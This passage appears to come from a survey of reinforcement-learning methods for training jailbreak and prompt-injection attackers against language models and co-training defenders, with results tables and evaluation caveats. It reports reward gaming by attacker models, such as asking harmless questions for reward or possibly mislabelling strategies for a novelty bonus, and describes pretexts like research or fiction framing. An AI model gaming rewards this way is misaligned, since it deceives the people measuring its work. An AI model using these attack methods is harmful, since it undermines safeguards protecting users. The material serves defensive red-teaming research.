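In the first comparison, each attacker trained on a single task. Burzyński and colleagues chose four hard tasks for Gemma and four for gpt-oss-120b, which made twelve combinations of task and target. They trained three attackers with each method on each combination. The table shows how often a single attempt by attackers trained with the curriculum succeeded against the original target. The task numbers refer to different tasks for Gemma and gpt-oss-120b.

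| Target | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4, no reasoning | 0.4% | 11.5% | 0.9% | 50.1% |
| Gemma 4, with reasoning | 11% | 0.3% | 5.1% | 34% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 26.4% | 61.1% | 59.2% | 32.6% |

The curriculum had the highest average in all twelve combinations. The other two methods scored 0% or 0.1% in all but two cases. Direct training scored 16.0% on the third gpt-oss-120b task, and the propensity bound scored 9.8% on Gemma's fourth task without reasoning.

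Three of the curriculum's twelve averages are below 1%, but these understate the attackers' progress because an answer counts as a success only if it contains all six kinds of detail. On the first Gemma task without reasoning, only 0.4% of answers contained all six, but 78.5% contained at least four. The attackers had mostly overcome the refusals but failed to get complete answers.

The propensity bound also elicited partial answers. On the third gpt-oss-120b task, 71.5% of answers contained at least three kinds of detail, but only 1.4% contained four or more. With this bound, the attacker kept refusing to write attacks in 40 of 48 single-task runs, so some partial answers were probably replies to the attacker's refusals. Burzyński and colleagues print a rare example in which such a reply got full marks.

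They tested two possible remedies on one gpt-oss-120b task. A warm start stopped the attacker from refusing, but only one of three runs then had any success, with a rate of 7.8%. Increasing the group size from 64 prompts to 256 did not stop the refusals, although two of those three runs had only a quarter of the usual number of steps. Better settings may exist. The comparison also used a new version of the propensity bound. This version used a different willing model and smaller groups than Chowdhury and colleagues did, and calculated the correction over all the tokens of an answer instead of at most 64.

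Testing on tasks where an attacker without reinforcement learning had never succeeded also favoured methods that deal with sparse reward. When Burzyński and colleagues tried the four Gemma tasks on the less resistant gpt-oss-120b, direct training did slightly better than the curriculum on three, with success rates between 86% and 91%. On the fourth, direct training scored zero in all three runs, while the curriculum averaged 71%. Direct training can therefore work very well when early successes are available, but it was less reliable than the curriculum.

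### Several tasks at once

The methods ranked differently when one attacker trained on several tasks together. Burzyński and colleagues randomly selected eight tasks for training and held out 39 for testing. In the curriculum, each task had its own position in the sequence of targets, so the attacker could face the original target on an easy task while still practising against a weakened version on a hard one. The table gives average success rates on the 39 held-out tasks.

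| Target | Direct training | Propensity bound | Curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4, no reasoning | 7.0% | 60.0% | 44.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 56.4% | 62.8% | 54.3% |

The propensity bound did best on both targets and on the eight training tasks. All the attackers trained with it stopped refusing. Direct training slightly outperformed the curriculum on gpt-oss-120b, but on Gemma two of its three runs had almost no success.

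Chowdhury and colleagues suggested in September 2025 that a mixed set of tasks can act as a natural curriculum, in which the attacker succeeds on the easier tasks first and what it learns there helps it with the harder ones. Suppose the attacker starts with a 5% success rate on one task and 0.01% on another. A group of 64 prompts has a 96% chance of containing a success on the easy task, but less than a 1% chance on the hard one, so an attacker trained only on the hard task learns almost nothing. If it trains on both, the easy task can teach it a general approach, which may raise its success rate on the hard task enough for that task to provide rewards too.

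The results for direct training fit this explanation. An attacker with only the warm start could already succeed at many tasks on gpt-oss-120b, so eight randomly selected tasks probably included some easy ones. Against Gemma, the attacker may have had too few early successes to learn from. The propensity bound could have recovered for the same reason, if the attacker was more willing to attempt some tasks and learned from those to attempt the rest.

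Burzyński and colleagues present this only as a hypothesis that their results support. The two comparisons differ in more than the number of tasks, since the single tasks were unusually hard and the multi-task attackers made more attempts per step. The failed test with larger groups suggests that extra attempts alone do not explain the propensity bound's recovery, but it covered only one task. A better test would vary the mix of easy and hard tasks with the number of attempts fixed.

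### Why the steps must be small

Burzyński and colleagues tested how gradual the curriculum has to be by varying its settings on another Gemma task, with three runs for each setting. With three versions of the target, at 100%, 50% and 0% of the alteration, every run reached the original target and then failed. With six or eleven versions, the attackers did consistently well.

The jump from the halfway version to the original was probably too large. An attacker can adapt to a stronger target only if some of its existing prompts still earn a reward against it. If its success rate drops from 60% to 5%, nearly every group of 64 prompts still contains a success to reinforce, but if it drops to 0.01%, almost no group does and the reward is sparse again.

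Moving on too early can have the same effect. When the required average score was 20 instead of 60, one of three runs got stuck before it reached the original target. Requirements between 40 and 90 all worked, but at 90 the attacker took almost twice as long to reach the original target as at 60. The exact requirement seems to matter little as long as the attacker mostly masters each version before it faces the next.

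*Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts* uses intermediate versions of a model for measurement instead of training. It estimates how often a model complies with harmful requests by measuring compliance at several points between a less safe version and the original, then extending the trend. This worked better than earlier methods that used only the two endpoints. The intermediate versions mix the two models' predictions rather than their weights, but the result likewise suggests that behaviour can change gradually enough between two versions of a model to be useful.

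### Comparison with Jailbreak-R1

Jailbreak-R1 finishes training its attacker on a mildly weakened copy of the target, so the attacker then faces the original without further training. In a typical run shown by Burzyński and colleagues, the average score dropped each time the target became stronger, including at the change to the original, and recovered only with further training. An attacker whose training stopped just before the last change would have missed this recovery. How much Jailbreak-R1 loses this way is unknown, because the gap depends on how weak its last copy is, and Burzyński and colleagues did not test Jailbreak-R1.

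Jailbreak-R1 also changes targets on a fixed schedule, whereas Curriculum of Models waits for a high enough score. The failed run with the low score requirement shows that training can fail when targets change too soon. However, waiting is easier with one task, because the attacker can repeat it indefinitely. A single-task run uses 25,600 attempts, while Jailbreak-R1 makes six per request.

Unlike Jailbreak-R1, Curriculum of Models has no reward for variety, and its attackers tended towards one approach even when they trained separately on different tasks. They often addressed the target as an expert or teacher and presented the request as education or research. In one run that Burzyński and colleagues followed closely, the prompts were openly adversarial at first and shifted to this academic style as the target became stronger. The curriculum can therefore help an attacker find a disguise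 that works on the original target, but a developer would need another method to find the target's other weaknesses.

### Access, repeated runs and judges

All three methods need more access to the target than an ordinary user has. Active Attacks retrains the target, and Curriculum of Models alters its weights. The propensity bound needs the probability that the original target assigns to complete answers, as well as a version of the target that is more likely to produce them. As with Auto-RT, outside testers are therefore mostly limited to open models. They can try the resulting prompts on closed models, but the attacks may not transfer.

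Three runs per setting are also few when the results vary so much. On the second Gemma task without reasoning, the curriculum averaged 11.5%, with runs ranging from 0% to 26%. Burzyński and colleagues used one attacker model and a narrow set of tasks, partly because of cost. A single-task run cost about $50 and a multi-task run about $200.

The success rates also depend on an automated judge, gpt-oss-120b, which supplied both the training rewards and the final scores. Burzyński and colleagues checked it by re-scoring 1,024 answers to the curriculum's attackers with five other models. The other models' verdicts of success or failure matched those of gpt-oss-120b in 77.7% to 89.6% of cases. When gpt-oss-120b scored the same answers twice, its verdicts matched in 92.9% of cases. The strictest of the other models usually rejected answers because it classed the procedure they described as not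 real. The researchers acknowledge that human experts would have to settle such disagreements.

Most of the other judges passed Gemma's answers more often than gpt-oss-120b did, so the success rates on Gemma may be too low. All five other judges were stricter than gpt-oss-120b on its own answers, which suggests that it scores them too leniently and that the success rates on that target are too high. The check used only answers from the four tasks chosen for Gemma, even when gpt-oss-120b was the target, so it does not directly cover the gpt-oss-120b results in the main comparison. It also included no answers obtained with the propensity bound or direct training, so another judge might have measured different gaps between the three methods.

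## Training attackers and defenders together (2026)

Most earlier work trained the attacker against a target that stayed fixed or changed according to a plan, and left repairing the target for later. Co-training also trains the target, now called the defender, on the attacker's successful attacks. Once the defender resists those attacks, the attacker has to find new ones. The aim is a more robust defender as well as a strong attacker, whereas Active Attacks retrained its target mainly to push the attacker towards new attacks.

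### A curriculum without prepared stages

A co-trained defender starts out fairly easy to attack and gets harder as it learns, so researchers don't have to prepare weakened copies or decide when to switch between them. Wallace and colleagues saw this pattern in small experiments at OpenAI. The attacker's success rate rose as it found a strategy, dropped when the defender learned to resist that strategy, and recovered when the attacker switched to another. The attacks started simple and became more complex later in training.

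Joint training works only while the attacker and defender stay roughly matched. Their rewards are opposites, so when every attack fails, the reward becomes sparse for both. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that the defender dominates when both models start from scratch, because deflecting weak attacks is easier than discovering good ones.

*DACE* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes two failures that reinforce each other. The attacker settles on a few successful rewordings, so the defender practises against only those, and the defender becomes vulnerable again to older attacks it no longer encounters.

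### AdvGRPO's separate rewards

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft published their co-training method, AdvGRPO, in June 2026. To keep the defender from dominating, they first train the attacker alone to write single messages to GPT-4.1. The attacker can then move on to conversations or to co-training, in which each model trains for ten steps while the other stays frozen.

GPT-4.1 also serves as the judge and gives several scores. The first scores the defender's answer much as SEMA's reward does. The second rates the attacker's own message:

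P = f × (s + c) / 2

Here f measures how faithful the message is to the original request, s how well it follows the assigned strategy, and c how coherent it is, all from 0 to 1. A fluent message that no longer reflects the request scores close to zero. This score can vary even when the defender refuses everything, so the attacker can still learn from it. Attackers that reason before they write get a third score, which falls to zero if the reasoning turns into a refusal. One such attacker scored almost zero on this measure at first but stopped censoring itself after about ten training steps.

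If the program added these scores directly, the one that varied most would dominate. Suppose two of four messages score 0.1 for the answer and 0.2 for the wording, while the other two score 0 and 0.8. AdvGRPO gives the wording half the weight of the answer, so the totals are 0.2 and 0.4, and training would favour the pair that got nothing from the defender. AdvGRPO therefore uses Group reward-Decoupled Policy Optimization (GDPO), which normalises each score within the group before adding them. The first pair then gets +1 for the answer and −1 for the wording, which total +0.5 after weighting, and the second pair totals −0.5. This does not stop GRPO from magnifying small differences within each score.

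The defender's reward rises as the attack score falls. Half of its training requests are harmless, and it earns reward for giving relevant, detailed answers to them, so it would lose reward by refusing everything.

#### Results for the attacker

Training raised a 14-billion-parameter attacker's success rate against GPT-4.1 on HarmBench requests from 33.0% to 79.5% with a single message, and from 60.0% to 91.0% in closed-loop conversations of up to five turns. An open-loop SEMA attacker built from the same base model reached 84.5%.

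AdvGRPO had the advantage of training against GPT-4.1, but it also led SEMA by 9 to 10.5 points on three models it had never attacked in training, including Llama 3.1 8B, SEMA's usual training target. On AdvBench, the source of both attackers' training requests, SEMA led on three of the four models. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that reading the replies helps an attacker handle unfamiliar requests. The two methods also differ in their rewards and training targets, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reading replies.

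#### Results for the defender

All the defenders started from Qwen2.5-7B. The table compares them with two earlier co-training methods. In Self-RedTeam, one model plays both roles, and AdvGame trains two models on pairs of better and worse outputs. WildJailbreak and DAN are collections of jailbreaks, and the ones in DAN come from people who shared them online. XSTest contains harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

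| Defender | Attack success, HarmBench | Attack success, WildJailbreak | Attack success, DAN | Harmless requests answered, WildJailbreak | Harmless requests answered, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 18.8% | 85.9% | 39.3% | 99.2% | 95.6% |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 41.1% | 36.6% | 98.4% | 82.8% |
| AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% | 94.4% | 81.2% |
| AdvGRPO, 7B attacker | 8.1% | 31.7% | 25.7% | 95.6% | 95.6% |
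| AdvGRPO, 14B attacker | 4.7% | 21.2% | 24.0% | 88.8% | 93.6% |

Training against the larger attacker produced a safer defender, but it failed to answer 11.2% of WildJailbreak's harmless requests, up from 0.8% before training. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that training preserved compliance with harmless requests, which fits the XSTest results better than the WildJailbreak ones. AdvGame's defender resisted WildJailbreak and DAN attacks much better than theirs. They think their defender may have done poorly against DAN because its attacker used too few kinds of attack.

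These AdvGRPO figures come from single training runs. In a separate test with three runs per version, WildJailbreak attacks succeeded 21.8% of the time on average with the attacker's head start and 32.1% without it. The results without the head start had a standard deviation of 16.9 points, so the size of the head start's benefit is very uncertain.

### TriPlay-RL also trains the judge

*TriPlay-RL* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) had already added a third learner, a judge, in January. The attacker, defender and judge train in turn, all by GRPO. The defender receives a reward of −1 for an unsafe answer, 0 for a plain refusal and 1 for an answer that is both safe and helpful. The judge learns to classify answers into these three categories, using the majority votes of several other models as labels.

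With a 14-billion-parameter model in each role, the attacker's success rate against Qwen3-8B rose from 21.8% to 67.8%, and the success rate of JailbreakBench attacks against the defender fell from 31.5% to 4.6%. The judge's accuracy rose from 97.0% to 98.2%. A 4-billion-parameter judge improved only from 48.2% to 56.2%, which makes it a poor source of rewards for the other models.

Tan and colleagues also tested what kept the attacker's prompts varied. They removed the other two learners, the penalty for resembling earlier successes, or both. A higher variety score means the prompts are less alike.

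| Defender and judge also train | Penalty for similar prompts | Variety | Success on Nemotron Nano 8B | Success on Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.588 | 85.4% | 6.6% |
| Yes | No | 0.514 | 90.9% | 6.0% |
| No | Yes | 0.156 | 95.1% | 2.8% |
| No | No | 0.004 | 98.2% | 0.2% |

Training the other models increased variety far more than the penalty did. Without either, the attacker repeated fixed templates that nearly always worked on one weak model and almost never on a stronger one. The paper's text gives the success rate on the stronger model as 2.8%, apparently copied from the row above in the table. Tan and colleagues cannot control how fast each model improves, and warn that one could outpace the others and destabilise training.

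### GPT-Red

OpenAI's GPT-Red (July 2026) applies co-training on a much larger scale, mainly to prompt injection and to a lesser extent to jailbreaks. Wallace and colleagues started from GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time, and used roughly as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for one of the company's recent commercial models.

The attacker can also try a draft on the defender, read the result and revise the draft before submitting a final version. In a test with an untrained attacker, revising in this way succeeded more often than the same number of independent attempts. To widen the range of tasks, OpenAI converted ordinary training exercises, such as web searches and programming, into exercises in which the attacker may alter one piece of outside material. The attacker earns no reward for an attack that breaks the rules, for example by altering something a real adversary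 could not reach. The defender has to resist the attack and finish its original task, so it can't earn full reward by stopping work.

GPT-Red trains against many defenders with different weaknesses because training against a single opponent led to repetitive attacks. In an early run against nine frozen defenders, attacks that worked on one often failed on others, which suggests the attacker had learned to look for each model's weaknesses. Attackers trained against a fixed defender did well against that model but worse against others.

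The main model to benefit is GPT-5.6, which OpenAI trained partly on GPT-Red's attacks. Wallace and colleagues kept the strongest attacks and some whole types of task out of this training, and GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of the attacks in these tests. When GPT-Red made new attacks on GPT-5.6 in scenarios from a public prompt-injection contest, fewer than 4% succeeded. After a person corrected one grading error, the results showed that all the human-written attacks from the contest had failed. On one especially difficult class of direct attack, GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of attempts and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%.

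OpenAI ran all these tests itself, and GPT-5.6 differs from GPT-5.1 in more than its exposure to GPT-Red. The figure of under 4% also comes from the attacker whose methods the defender had trained on. The human attacks are more independent, but their writers could not adapt them to GPT-5.6. None of these figures measures resistance to requests for forbidden information, so they are weak evidence about jailbreaks in the strict sense.

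### How much variety the attacker loses

AdvGRPO's attackers increasingly presented requests as research for a thriller or crime novel. A bonus for less predictable text made the settings more varied, but the attackers kept the same basic pretext, and the bonus reduced their success rate from 83.9% to 73.4%. A later Microsoft study, *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026), measured this loss of variety more closely.

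Tava trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen attacker against a smaller defender, Phi-4-mini, in three runs, each with 24 updates to the attacker and 12 to the defender. The attacker's reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure, with nothing for variety. At intervals, the attacker wrote eight attacks for each of 26 AdvBench requests that it had not trained on. Tava measured the average distance in meaning between attacks on the same request and divided it by the same average for the untrained attacker. A ratio of 1 means the attacks are as varied as they were before training.

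| Run | Variety kept | Variety kept, similar lengths compared | First-attempt success, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 4% → 85% |
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0% → 58% |
| 3 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0% → 77% |

Tava scored these successes against the original defender, so they reflect the attacker's progress and not changes in the defender. In two runs, the variety of attacks rose to 1.41 and 1.66 times its starting level before falling as the attacker concentrated on attacks that worked. Fiction and hypothetical situations accounted for 14% of successful attacks in the first three updates and 63% in the last three.

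Part of the measured loss arises because the attacks grew longer, and longer texts tend to score as more alike. Comparing attacks of similar length reduces the loss from nearly 40% to about 30%, but this correction is imperfect because most of the later attacks fell into the longest group.

The three runs agree closely, but they all used the same 26 requests, so their agreement does not show that the loss would be as large on other requests. Tava had prepared larger test sets but stopped before using them, after checks had shown low variety in every run. Stopping at that point may make the result look somewhat more certain than it is.

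#### The likely cause

Tava (2026), in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, then looked for the cause of the narrowing. After twelve updates, an attacker facing a frozen defender had kept 0.496 of its variety, while one facing a learning defender had kept 0.891. This agrees with the TriPlay-RL experiment, but each setup was run only once. In the three earlier runs, variety after just eight updates ranged from 0.79 to 1.08, so chance could explain much of the difference.

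The reward itself is a more likely cause of the narrowing. From the first update onwards, successful attacks were more alike than attacks overall, and attacks that resembled an earlier success worked 10 to 15 percentage points more often than those that resembled an earlier failure. GRPO reinforces these similar attacks. A defender that is also learning slows the narrowing by blocking some of them, but does not stop it.

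#### What this implies for diversity rewards

These results strengthen the case for rewarding variety directly, but they do not show that such a reward would work, because neither study trained an attacker with one. In the TriPlay-RL test, penalizing similarity helped only a little once the defender was learning too. Jailbreak-R1's attacker also lost some variety later in training, even though it was rewarded for differing from the rest of the group.

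One possible reason is that these rewards compare texts, and an attacker can change its wording without changing its approach. Yu and colleagues therefore reward variety of strategy. They sort attacks into 12 kinds of harm and 10 styles, and count past attacks in each of the 120 combinations. An attack in the rarest combination gets the full bonus, and one in an overused combination gets none. Failed attacks get half the bonus, which still encourages the attacker to explore combinations where it has not yet succeeded.

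Yu and colleagues mix old attacks into the defender's training so that it does not forget how to resist them. They favour attacks that have often worked and those that have been tried only a few times, and drop an attack only after it fails repeatedly. They report better resistance to unfamiliar attacks and wider coverage of strategies than earlier co-training methods. However, the attacker names its own strategy, so it could in principle earn the novelty bonus by mislabelling a familiar one. Yu and colleagues check for this only after training. The attacker also gets no novelty bonus for an approach outside the 120 combinations.

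### False successes

More variety doesn't help if the attacks only appear to succeed. For example, SEMA's attacker learned to ask harmless questions when it was rewarded for avoiding refusals. In *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming*, Liu, Kemik and colleagues (2026) studied subtler errors at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, where they train an attacker against the safeguards of financial chatbots.

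One of its tasks is to get a particular piece of personal information, such as a phone number, past a detector. If the attacker leaves the number out or changes a digit, the detector finds nothing and the attack looks successful. In other tasks, the judge may credit an attack because the chatbot broke a different rule from the one the attack targeted. In co-training, such a mistake would mislead the attacker and teach the defender to avoid an answer that broke no relevant rule, leaving the real weakness unfixed.

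Liu, Kemik and colleagues propose a check for each problem. Before an attack earns any credit, a program confirms that it contains the exact information required, even if disguised. The judge then scores the answer against the rule the attacker was supposed to break. Missing answers and unreadable verdicts never count as successes, and the program leaves them out of training.

For the first check, they compared several programs on 800 examples from their attacker. The best, a specialised model called Jev, wrongly accepted 2.5% of the examples without the required information and wrongly rejected 3.0% of those with it. For the second, they searched the records of their usual judge, Claude Opus 4.8, for successes whose written explanations suggested the wrong goal. One of the researchers read 274 of these and confirmed that all were false. Jev rejected 223 of them (81.4%).

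That figure partly reflects Jev's strictness, since Jev also rejected about a third of the successes Opus recorded in a larger set. Some of those rejections may have been correct too, but nobody checked them by hand. The 274 cases also can't be used to estimate how common false successes are, because the researchers went looking for them. A second model, trained to imitate Opus, agreed with Opus 92.3% of the time, but it could have learned Opus's mistakes along with its good judgements. All these tests used recorded answers, so it is still unknown whether the checks would produce a better attacker.

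### Trained attackers as a safety test

A confirmed success by a trained attacker proves that the defender has a weakness, but a low success rate is much harder to interpret, especially after co-training. Bullwinkel and colleagues stop training when the attack score levels off, because further training could overfit the defender to one narrow kind of attack. Judging by that score alone, a developer might conclude that the defender was safe, yet 24% of DAN's jailbreaks still worked on their best defender.

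A fair test therefore needs attacks that the defender has not trained on, both from people and from other attacker models. It should also include old attacks, to check whether the defender has forgotten how to resist them. A new attacker trained against the finished defender would be a harder test than the original attacker, which may have stopped exploring.

The success rate should also be reported with a measure of how varied the attacks are. By the end of Tava's runs, at least one of eight attempts succeeded on every request, so the success rate could not rise any further, but the attacks had become more alike. Finally, someone has to read a random sample of the judge's verdicts, including those on attacks it judged to have failed. Checking only suspicious successes, as the bank's study did, cannot show how often the judge is wrong or how many real weaknesses it misses.
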